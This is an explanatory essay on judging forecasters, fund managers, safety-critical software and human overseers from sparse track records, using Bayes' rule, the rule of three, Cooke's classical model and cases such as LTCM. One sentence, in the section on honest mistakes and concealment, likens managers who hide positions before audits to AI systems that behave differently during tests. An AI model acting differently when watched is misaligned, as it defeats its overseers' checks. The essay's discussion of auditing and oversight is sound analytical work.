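Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a correct call should change the ministry's opinion. Suppose 80 per cent of forecasters are careful. They warn in 10 per cent of the years just before a crisis and in 1 per cent of other years. The remaining 20 per cent are reckless and warn in 30 per cent of all years, regardless of the evidence. Out of 100 forecasters, 8 careful and 6 reckless ones will call the next crisis, so

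**probability that a caller is reckless = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 43 per cent.**

A correct call more than doubles the probability that a forecaster is reckless, although most of those who make one are still careful. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, show that what a success implies about a person depends on the ratio between the two groups' success rates. If half of the able people and 5 per cent of an equal number of less able people succeed, 91 per cent of the successes are able. Among the forecasters, the reckless are three times as likely to succeed, so success counts against a forecaster.

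Forecasters' records in quiet years distinguish the two groups much better. Each false alarm multiplies the odds that a forecaster is reckless by 30 (0.30/0.01), and each quiet year without a false alarm multiplies them by about 0.71 (0.70/0.99). For someone who called the crisis, ten quiet years change the probability as follows.

| False alarms in ten quiet years | Probability that the caller is reckless |
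|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 98% |

These figures count each year's warning as a separate judgement. But an economist who warns about the same housing bubble three years in a row has arguably made only one judgement, and perhaps a good one made early.

The ministry cares more about what to believe after a warning than about the forecaster's character. If a crisis follows 5 per cent of years, the probability that one follows a warning depends heavily on who gave the warning.

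| Who gives the warning | Probability of a crisis |
|---|---|
| A reckless forecaster | 5% |
| Someone who called the last crisis | 7% |
| A forecaster chosen at random | 10% |
| Someone who called the last crisis and had no false alarms in ten quiet years | 25% |
| A careful forecaster | 34% |

Forecasters who predicted the last crisis are more likely than a random forecaster to predict the next one (19 per cent against 14). But their warnings deserve less attention, because so many of them would have warned of a crisis whether or not one was coming.

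### Leaving out the quiet years

A precise score doesn't solve this problem if it covers only the crises. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable one. The best possible forecast was the predictable part. An "extremist" forecaster knew just as much but always added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

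| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is the best forecaster of extreme outcomes, although it is by far the worst overall. Anyone the public judges only after disasters therefore has a reason to keep predicting them. Lerch and colleagues mention the Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake. The supreme court acquitted them three years later, but other scientists may well have concluded that it is safer to warn.

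### When false alarms are worth having

Some false alarms are worth tolerating if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. *Short term prediction of extreme returns based on the recurrence interval analysis* (2016) scores warnings by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. On this measure, the careful forecasters in the example score 0.09 and the reckless ones score 0. The paper also measures a warning's usefulness by comparing the losses of investors who follow it with the losses of those who ignore it. The result depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

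Suppose that an unexpected crisis costs the ministry 20 times as much as an unneeded preparation, and that preparing in time prevents the damage. Suppose also that another forecaster, a nervous one, warns in 60 per cent of the years before a crisis and in 30 per cent of other years. If a crisis follows 5 per cent of years, the average annual cost, as a multiple of the cost of one unneeded preparation, is as follows.

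| What the ministry does | Average annual cost |
|---|---|
| Never prepares | 1.00 |
| Follows the reckless forecaster | 0.99 |
| Prepares every year | 0.95 |
| Follows the careful forecaster | 0.91 |
| Follows the nervous forecaster | 0.69 |

The nervous forecaster is the best adviser here, despite raising false alarms in about three of every ten quiet years, as long as a crisis costs between about 11 and 33 times as much as an unneeded preparation. The reckless forecaster is never the best choice, whatever a crisis costs, because that forecaster's warnings are unrelated to the danger. If missing a crisis would be ruinous enough, the ministry should prepare every year.

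So counting false alarms is not enough, and a ministry that punishes every false alarm may end up with advisers who never warn. Bloomberg's *What Are Economists Getting Wrong Today?* cites a study by Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund, which found that economists' consensus forecasts a year earlier had predicted none of the 49 recessions of 2009. A few individuals may have warned even though the consensus did not, but its failure is a serious objection to Denrell's advice to prefer people with decent, unexceptional records.

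For investors, the size of gains and losses also matters. Taleb adds in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that a good record on yes-or-no forecasts may even go with bad results. A fund that loses 1 per cent in nine years out of ten and gains 30 per cent in the tenth is usually wrong but makes money overall. But constant protection against crashes can be expensive. John Hussman's hedged stock fund lost only 6 per cent in the bear market of 2007 to 2009, then 41 per cent in the bull market that lasted until 2021, according to Zacks' *Hussman Strategic Market Cycle Fund* (2025). The combined loss was about 45 per cent.

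### Calls with a mechanism and a date

A forecaster who explained in advance how a crisis would happen deserves more credit than one who only said it would. The US economist Dean Baker wrote in 2004 that a housing crash would cut prices by 30 per cent or more in some areas and bring back recession. In November 2006, according to INTHEBLACK's *6 economists who predicted the global financial crisis*, he predicted that falling housing investment and consumer spending would probably cause a recession in 2007. The recession began in December 2007, so his 2006 forecast was right with only a few weeks to spare, and his 2004 forecast was about three years early. Investors who acted on the 2004 forecast might have run out of money or patience before it came true.

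A caller who states a mechanism also gives the ministry more to check, because a mechanism implies a sequence of events. Suppose 60 per cent of careful callers correctly name the cause of a crisis beforehand, but only 15 per cent of reckless ones do. Then about 16 per cent of the callers who named the cause are reckless, instead of 43 per cent.

Bezemer's *No One Saw This Coming* (2009) presents evidence that accounting models, which track debts and flows of money through the economy, helped people anticipate the 2008 crisis, while the equilibrium models common in policymaking did not. This is a plausible reason to think that some of the people who predicted the crisis weren't just lucky. But Bezemer started with people who had been right. To know how far to trust the method, we would also need to know how often others using it had warned of crises that never came.

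### After the crash

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, warned the International Monetary Fund in 2006 of a housing bust and a deep recession. Keohane lists three of Roubini's forecasts from October 2008 to March 2009: that the US government would have to close the markets for a week or two, that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year. The markets stayed open, oil ended the year just under $80 and the index closed above 1,115.

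These misses are weaker evidence than they look, because Keohane chose them to make a point and all three assumed that the same crisis would get worse. They may amount to only one or two independent errors. Roubini also wasn't gloomy every year. Fortune's *Nouriel Roubini call me Dr. Boom* (May 2014) reported that he thought many of the risks to the world economy had receded.

The hedge fund manager John Paulson left a fuller record because funds report annual returns. His firm made $15 billion from the housing crisis in 2007. Its Advantage Plus fund gained 17 per cent in 2010 and then lost about half its value in 2011, according to Reuters' *Paulson's Advantage Plus Fund cut in half in 2011* (2012). By the end of 2014, clients had lost more than 66 per cent in four years, according to Financial Advisor's *Paulson Suffers Second-Worst Year As Advantage Fund Falls 36%* (2015), so the fund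 would have had to almost triple to recover.

The 2011 loss came from a bet on a US recovery rather than from pessimism. Paulson had bought shares in large banks, as Fortune's *The best and worst of Wall Street 2011 hedge funds* (2011) explains, and the fund used borrowed money, which magnified the loss. Over the same four years, Paulson's merger fund gained 18 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for similar funds. He had specialised in mergers since 1994, and they provide many separate deals on which to judge a manager. An investor attracted by the single famous bet could have done much better by looking at the merger fund.

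The bank analyst Meredith Whitney became famous for warning in 2007 that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend. In December 2010, she predicted 50 to 100 sizable defaults on the bonds of US cities and states, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors withdrew about $14 billion from municipal bond funds in the following weeks, according to Fortune's *Meredith Whitney was right* (2012). Defaults in 2011 totalled less than $1 billion, as Cendrowski (2011) reports in *Municipal bond meltdown*. Whitney later started a hedge fund, which lost 11 per cent in the first eleven months of 2014 while the average hedge fund gained 2 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Meredith Whitney's hedge fund and how it sputtered in its debut year* (2015).

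Journalists like to write about people who predicted a crisis and whose later forecasts failed, so these cases cannot show how often that happens. To find the rate, someone would have to follow everyone who predicted the 2008 crash, including those who never became famous.

### One hit and many bad months

Hedge funds that did well in weak months also tended to do well the following year, but a record over many months is better evidence than a single famous call. The funds were ranked on every weak month, including those in which they lost money, whereas people noticed the famous call because it was right. Luck also affects a long run of results much less than a single one.

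Ranking funds by how they did in weak months could still favour a fund that is always pessimistic, just as scoring forecasters on extreme outcomes favours those who make extreme forecasts. The researchers guarded against this by judging the funds on the whole of the next year. The ministry can likewise check how a candidate who did well in past downturns performed afterwards.

### What to ask for

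Anyone who recommends an economist for predicting a past crisis should be able to provide that person's other forecasts, especially those from quiet years. The ministry should check whether each warning had a deadline and defined what would count as a crisis, and what the economist expected to happen first. It could also ask when, if ever, the economist withdrew the warning, since someone who never withdraws one is little help in deciding when to stop preparing.

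If the forecasts are probabilities, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping them by the probability the forecaster gave rather than by what happened. This checks the economist's calibration, but crises are so few that the ministry would have to include lesser events such as bank failures and sharp falls in lending.

Many people recommended for having called a past crisis will have no written record of what they said in uneventful years. In that case, the ministry should give the call little weight and start keeping a record now by asking them the same monthly questions it asks its other candidates.

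## Records that contain no failures

Some records contain no errors to count. The finance ministry will see them mainly when it chooses people and systems whose job is to avoid disasters, such as the manager of its reserve fund or the software that settles payments between banks. Suppose the software has run for 1,000 working days without a failure. That record may not show that the software would be safe in a panic, because very few of those days may have resembled one.

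### The rule of three

If the software has the same probability *p* of failing each day, independently of other days, the probability of *n* days without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Its probability drops to 5 per cent when

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

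**upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*.**

When a record contains no failures, statisticians use the rule of three, which sets the 95 per cent upper limit on the daily failure rate at about three divided by the number of days observed. After 1,000 working days without a failure, the limit is 0.3 per cent a day, which would still allow about three failures every four years.

The limit holds with 95 per cent confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true rate were above the limit, there would be at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing a record this clean. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how safe the software seemed beforehand.

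Now suppose only ten of the 1,000 days resembled a crisis. For the failure rate in a crisis, *n* is 10, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Software with a 20 per cent chance of failing on each crisis day would still have an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten such days without a failure, even if it never failed on calm days. At 95 per cent confidence, a record of ten crisis days without a failure puts an upper limit of about 26 per cent on the chance of failure per crisis day. This limit assumes that the ten days were independent. If they all came from one panic and amounted to only two independent trials, the limit would be 78 per cent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako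 and Muhammad, 2025) cites work showing that even small departures from independence can matter a good deal.

The ministry may care less about the failure rate than about whether the software will survive the next panic. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance of repeating a clean run of any length is therefore 50 per cent. After 1,000 clean days, the software has a 91 per cent chance of surviving another 100 days of the same kind. After ten clean crisis days, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving ten more.

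### Carrying a clean record into new conditions

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work out how much of a clean record can carry over when conditions change. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through a city in winter and will now do so in summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of the situations it meets in winter and 9 per cent in summer, so an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. On that basis, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace about 120 such situations in summer.

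The old record helps only up to a point. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the guaranteed confidence that the summer failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 was 84.4 per cent. Adding the 1,000 failure-free winter situations raised it to 89.9 per cent. More winter driving would add little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

Even an exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 is too generous for the ministry. The calculation assumes that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, but a panic is worse by definition. Without another argument linking calm days to crises, the ministry may be able to infer almost nothing about the crisis failure rate from the calm days.

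### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met this problem in aviation, where the usual requirement for critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

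Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Faster testing could in principle shorten the wait. Flight software may have to process ten inputs a second, but if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to about 16 months. Testers could likewise put payment software through thousands of simulated panics in a week, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulation.

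Engineers can test a bridge with far more weight than it will ever carry, because a bridge that survives a heavier load should survive a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale of stress. It fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be obviously extreme. If a panic is an unfamiliar combination of events and not just a busier day, a system that coped with very busy days may still fail. A backup system helps less than one might hope, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

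The target for cars is less demanding, but road testing alone still cannot realistically show that a car meets it. American drivers have slightly more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would require 275 million miles of driving without a death. According to Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

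### What prior knowledge adds

The later work uses Bayes' rule to combine a clean record with what was known beforehand, for example from inspecting the design. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors often have to invent a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible failure rate), and that with so few failures the result may depend heavily on the prior they invent. Their conservative method needs only a statement the assessor can defend, such as "90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than required", and finds the least favourable distribution that fits it.

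In this case, that distribution puts the remaining 10 per cent just above the permitted failure rate *p*, where a clean record is least able to rule it out. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1. After *n* clean miles, they are approximately

**9 × e^(*np*) to 1.**

Starting confidence of 90 per cent corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent to odds of 19 to 1, so *np* has to reach only ln(19/9), or about 0.75, instead of the 3 in the rule of three. This reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports the same figure. If the ministry were already 90 per cent confident that its payment software would practically never fail in a crisis, the ten clean crisis days would lower the limit from 26 to about 7 per cent.

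The prior confidence does most of the work here, and it may be misplaced. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety case that claims a failure probability of 1 in 10 million. If the claim has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the probability is 1 in 100 if it is wrong, the overall probability is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the claim more ambitious does not change it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) notes that the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant had both gone through costly safety assessments.

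Clean records can still support a more modest decision. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider software that has a probability *f* of containing no dangerous fault at all. If a faulty version fails with probability *p* on each use, then

**probability of surviving *n* uses = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.**

This never falls below *f*, however large *n* becomes. The second term does shrink, so regulators also need some evidence of successful use. A new airliner may have made only about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. Rushby and colleagues argue that certification makes sense if the test flights need only justify the first six months with a small fleet, and those months then justify the next six with a larger one.

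The ministry could introduce its payment software in the same way, starting with a small share of payments. But if no panic occurs during the expansion, the software will be handling every payment when the first panic arrives, with no more crisis experience than it had at the start. Limiting the damage from a failure is more dependable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate protection as well.

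### Manufacturing a clean record

In finance, someone can produce a clean record by taking the same risk that the record seems to rule out. A strategy with a 1 per cent chance of ruin each month has a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of surviving five years. After 60 clean months, the upper limit on the monthly chance of ruin is still about 5 per cent. Bringing it down to 1 per cent would take 25 years of clean months.

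Such a strategy is profitable while it lasts because someone pays the manager to take the risk. In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), Foster and Young imagine a manager called Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million.

1. Oz sells 111 contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if the stock market rises by an unusually large amount during the year. The chance of this is 10 per cent, so each contract sells for $100,000.
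2. He puts the $100 million and the proceeds, about $111 million in all, into government bills that pay 4 per cent.
3. In nine years out of ten, the contracts expire worthless and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5 per cent.
4. In the tenth, Oz pays the buyers $111 million, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million.

The fund has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years without a crash, and Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees over that time. In 2001 the economist Andrew Lo described a less transparent version, which sells insurance against a stock market fall of more than about 7 per cent over the next few months.

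Foster and Young prove that a manager without skill can copy any record of steady gains by making fair bets that risk the whole fund. A fair bet leaves the expected amount of money unchanged, so a manager who will either multiply the fund by *x* or lose everything has a 1/*x* chance of success. The chance of beating the market by 10 per cent is therefore 1/1.10, or 91 per cent, for one year and 1/1.10¹⁰, or 38.6 per cent, for ten years running. The manager doesn't need to know how a skilled rival earns the same returns.

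By the same reasoning, a manager who accepts a 1 per cent monthly chance of ruin can earn an extra 12.8 per cent a year until the ruin happens. Suppose 10 of 100 managers can earn this extra return through skill, without risk, and the other 90 match it by accepting the chance of ruin.

| Years without a crash | Copiers still in business | Chance that a surviving manager is skilled |
|---|---|---|
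| 0 | 90 | 10% |
| 5 | 49 | 17% |
| 10 | 27 | 27% |
| 20 | 8 | 55% |

The survivors all have identical records, so shrinking their scores or comparing their ranks cannot tell them apart. The only evidence about them is their survival, and that evidence accumulates very slowly.

### Why fee contracts don't separate them

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, show that investors can't screen out unskilled managers by designing a pay scheme, based on returns alone, that only skilled ones would accept. An earlier version of the paper covers the usual proposals.

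Many funds pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, but a copier's fund rises every year until it crashes, so this rule doesn't block any bonuses before the crash. Delaying the bonus doesn't help much either. In an example with a $100 million fund, the copier would collect about $43 million after ten years if the fund survived, and nothing if it crashed. The fund has a 38.6 per cent chance of surviving, so the expected bonus is about $17 million, in addition to the annual management fee. If the copier has to keep money in the fund, fair bets don't change the expected value of that stake, and the copier may be able to cancel the risk with private trades.

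Penalties for losses look more promising. Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A copier who imitates ten years of 10 per cent gains has a 61.4 per cent chance of losing the deposit, and breaks even only if the fees for success are at least

$10 million × 0.614/0.386 ≈ $15.9 million.

A skilled manager would not lose the deposit, but would forgo the extra 10 per cent a year it could have earned if invested. Over ten years, that comes to $10 million × (1.10¹⁰ − 1), or again $15.9 million. Any combination of fees and penalties that drives away the copier therefore drives away the skilled manager too. Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers need to set themselves apart by something other than their records, such as openness about their strategies.

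The argument assumes that the copier cares only about average earnings, although someone could approach that average by running several funds. Makarov and Plantin are more hopeful in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015). In their model, even managers with some skill may take hidden risks to look better, especially if they are impatient. Long-term contracts can deter this by basing the payment date on the manager's performance so far.

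### Scores that are harder to manipulate

Investors often judge funds by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that sells insurance against rare events makes small, steady gains, so its Sharpe ratio looks excellent until one of those events happens. Honest managers can produce such records too. In *Risk Premia* (2014), Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues compared standard strategies in shares, bonds, credit and currencies and found that those with higher Sharpe ratios tended to have returns more lopsided towards large losses. Following market trends was a clear exception, with good returns and a tendency towards large gains, so a high ratio alone does not show that a fund has a hidden risk of large losses.

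Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) designed a measure that managers without real information cannot expect to improve by selling such insurance or by changing their risk after a lucky start. For monthly returns *r* and a safe rate *r*₀, it is

**score = 12/(1 − ρ) × ln(average of [(1 + *r*)/(1 + *r*₀)]^(1 − ρ)).**

ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The score is roughly the steady yearly gain over the safe rate that this investor would consider as good as the fund's actual returns. When ρ is above 1, the power in the formula is negative, so a month that destroys most of the fund produces a very large term. The next table assumes a safe rate of zero and a ρ of 3. It compares a fund that beats the safe rate by 1 per cent in all 100 months with one that does so in the first 99 and loses 60 per cent in the last.

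| Record | Average yearly gain | Sharpe ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent every month | 12% | infinite | 11.9% |
| The same with one loss of 60 per cent | 4.7% | 0.22 | −19% |

After the disaster, the average and the Sharpe ratio both remain positive, while the new score falls far below zero. Over many managers or a very long time, the new score removes, on average, the advantage of hiding rare losses. But it cannot include a loss that has not happened, so the clean record still gets 11.9 per cent whether its manager is skilled or merely has not yet had a large loss.

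### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in 1994 under the bond trader John Meriwether. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund mostly bet that gaps between the prices of similar bonds would close. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998, it held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of its own capital.

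| Period | Approximate return after fees |
|---|---|
| 1994 (ten months) | 20% |
| 1995 | 43% |
| 1996 | 41% |
| 1997 | 17% |
| January to late September 1998 | −90% |

When investors rushed to safety after Russia's default in August 1998, the price gaps widened together, and the fund lost 44 per cent that month. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together a group of banks, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse. A dollar invested in the fund at the beginning had grown to about $2.80 by the end of 1997, but less than 30 cents remained after these losses.

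The partners had much of their own wealth in the fund, so they probably believed in it. Their bets had seemed well diversified because the price gaps had moved fairly independently in the years they had studied. In the crisis the gaps had a common cause, so dozens of separate positions behaved almost like a single bet.

### Honest mistakes and concealment

Foster and Young distinguish a con artist, who knows the excess returns are false, from an unskilled manager who sincerely believes in them. They say the difference hardly matters to investors, who lose the same money either way. It does matter to a ministry deciding how to check a candidate before the loss.

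An honest manager will answer questions and open the books, but the manager's own risk estimates will contain the same mistake as the strategy. The ministry needs someone else to examine the method, including which years the data cover and what would make separate positions fall together. Stress scenarios are useful because they don't require an estimate of how likely the event is. If a fund has $25 of assets for each dollar of capital, a 4 per cent fall in the assets wipes out the capital. Anyone who knows how much the fund has borrowed can work this out, even after four years of excellent returns. Heavy borrowing was also visible beforehand among the banks that suffered in both 1998 and 2008.

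If the manager is dishonest, the ministry can't rely on the documents it receives. It should get the list of positions directly from the brokers and banks that hold them, on dates the manager doesn't know in advance. Otherwise the manager can sell a dangerous position just before a report and buy it back afterwards. AI systems that behave differently during tests pose a similar problem. The ministry also needs to know how much the manager has borrowed in total. LTCM's lenders each knew their own dealings with the fund but not how much it had borrowed from everyone else. Even with full access, an auditor may miss the sale of insurance, because complex trades can disguise it.

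Near misses provide evidence when a record contains no failures. Suppose the payment software finished only minutes before the deadline on four of its ten crisis days, and one in five such delays elsewhere has led to a failure. This suggests a crisis failure rate of about 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 per cent, which is much more informative than a count of zero. The one-in-five figure might be quite different in a panic, however. Bishop and colleagues list near misses among the early indicators of how safe a vehicle will be, but stress that their relation to real accidents still has to be established. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take over from a self-driving car.

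Near misses are only useful if the log describes them in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records which count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. A safety monitor's log should therefore distinguish needless alarms from missed dangers. If an operator stepped in during a crisis, the log should also keep enough detail to reconstruct what the software would have done alone, because a safe outcome doesn't show whether the intervention was necessary.

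## Testing human experts and overseers before the emergency

If candidates' records contain hardly any crises, the ministry can get better evidence by testing them. It needs to test whether economists who will advise during a panic know how uncertain they are, and whether the people who oversee the payment software would notice if it went wrong.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-developed test for experts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that the model helped officials make decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

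1. The analyst collects about ten test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. One panel on food-borne illness had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).
2. For each test question, and for each question the analyst really cares about, every expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of being below the highest.
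3. The three numbers create four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. The analyst counts how many fell in each and calculates a calibration score.
4. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration is below a threshold get no weight.
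6. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions for the real questions, using these weights.

The calibration score measures how far the counts are from what they should be. If a share *s* of the *N* true answers fell in a range that should contain a share *p*, then

***T* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges.**

*T* is zero for a perfect match. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are three invented experts who each answered ten questions.

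| Expert's ranges | Answers below the lowest number | Answers between lowest and middle | Answers between middle and highest | Answers above the highest number | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Perhaps too wide | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Much too narrow | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The first expert scores about 460 times higher than the overconfident one. Information scores vary far less than calibration scores, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by sounding precise. A teaching example from TU Delft shows how the two scores combine.

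| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.007% |
| B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43% |
| C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 57% |

Expert A gave the most informative answers but gets practically no weight. Expert C gets more weight than B, despite a lower calibration score, because C's ranges were narrower and still fairly reliable.

### Results on held-back questions

The real questions in these studies seldom get answered, so researchers check the weighted forecast on test questions they have held back. With ten test questions, they calculate the weights from eight, score the weighted forecast on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

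Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighting experts by their performance on test questions with taking a simple average, using 33 studies with between 4 and 21 experts each. On the questions used to set the weights, weighting beat the simple average in all but one study. On held-back questions it did better in 26, which would happen by luck about once in 1,000 times. Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and weighting did better in 42.

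However, these wins are for the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, the weighted forecasts did worse, averaging 0.43 on held-back questions against 0.54 for the simple average. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.) They won because they were about twice as informative, which is roughly equivalent to halving the width of a 90 per cent range. Whether the narrower range is worth the poorer calibration depends on the decision. A ministry deciding how much money to set aside for a bank rescue may prefer a wide range that contains the true cost to a narrow one that is a little more likely to miss it.

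The experts did differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, much as D'Agostino and colleagues shuffled economists' errors, and found that luck could not explain the differences between the real experts. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individuals in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Weighting helped most when the panel included at least one very well-calibrated person. But each expert answered all the questions in the same study, so these results show that skill carries over between similar questions but don't show whether it carries over from a calm period to a crisis.

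The ministry has few ways to find such people without testing them. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) cites research in which neither credentials nor peer recommendations were associated with better judgements about uncertain facts. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that how much experts agreed did not predict how well their panel performed. In panels that were accurate overall, the experts who agreed with the others tended to be better, but in inaccurate panels they tended to be worse.

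### Do the test questions resemble the crisis?

The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones, but the two can be very different. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), analysts tested experts on past changes in food prices, then asked them about prices after Brexit, when the trading rules might change.

Hanea and colleagues, who favour testing, concede that little is known about what makes a good test question or how well experts can extend their knowledge to related subjects. They advise that test questions have exactly the same format as the real ones and require the same kind of thinking. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues add that predictions make better test questions than facts about the past. They used 13 predictions about the Great Barrier Reef,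 such as how much coral the next survey would find bleached, and compared the experts' answers with the survey results. Weighting the experts' answers could improve the forecasts, but there was no guarantee beforehand that it would.

A short test can also be unfair. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions can't establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. This is a good reason not to take small differences in weight seriously. The objection matters less for someone like the overconfident expert in the example, because a calibrated person would be very unlikely to give those answers. Like the economists' surveys, the test is better at finding the worst candidates than at ranking the rest.

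The calibration score also assumes that the test questions are independent, but questions about a single crisis are not. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that the 18 to 21 test questions in three social-science studies contained as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts rejected as many as 68 per cent. The ministry would therefore test its economists more fairly with questions about several panics than with twenty questions about 2008.

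### Approving everything

People who oversee automated systems need a different test, because their ordinary scores can be misleading. Suppose the ministry's software makes 10,000 payments, of which 100 are faulty. One overseer approves everything. Another stops 80 of the faulty payments but also stops 2 per cent of the good ones. The first overseer is right on 99 per cent of payments and the second on about 98 per cent, even though the first catches no faulty payments.

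| | Approves everything | Checks carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty payments stopped | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Good payments stopped by mistake | 0 of 9,900 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy if 20 per cent of payments were faulty | 80% | 94.4% |

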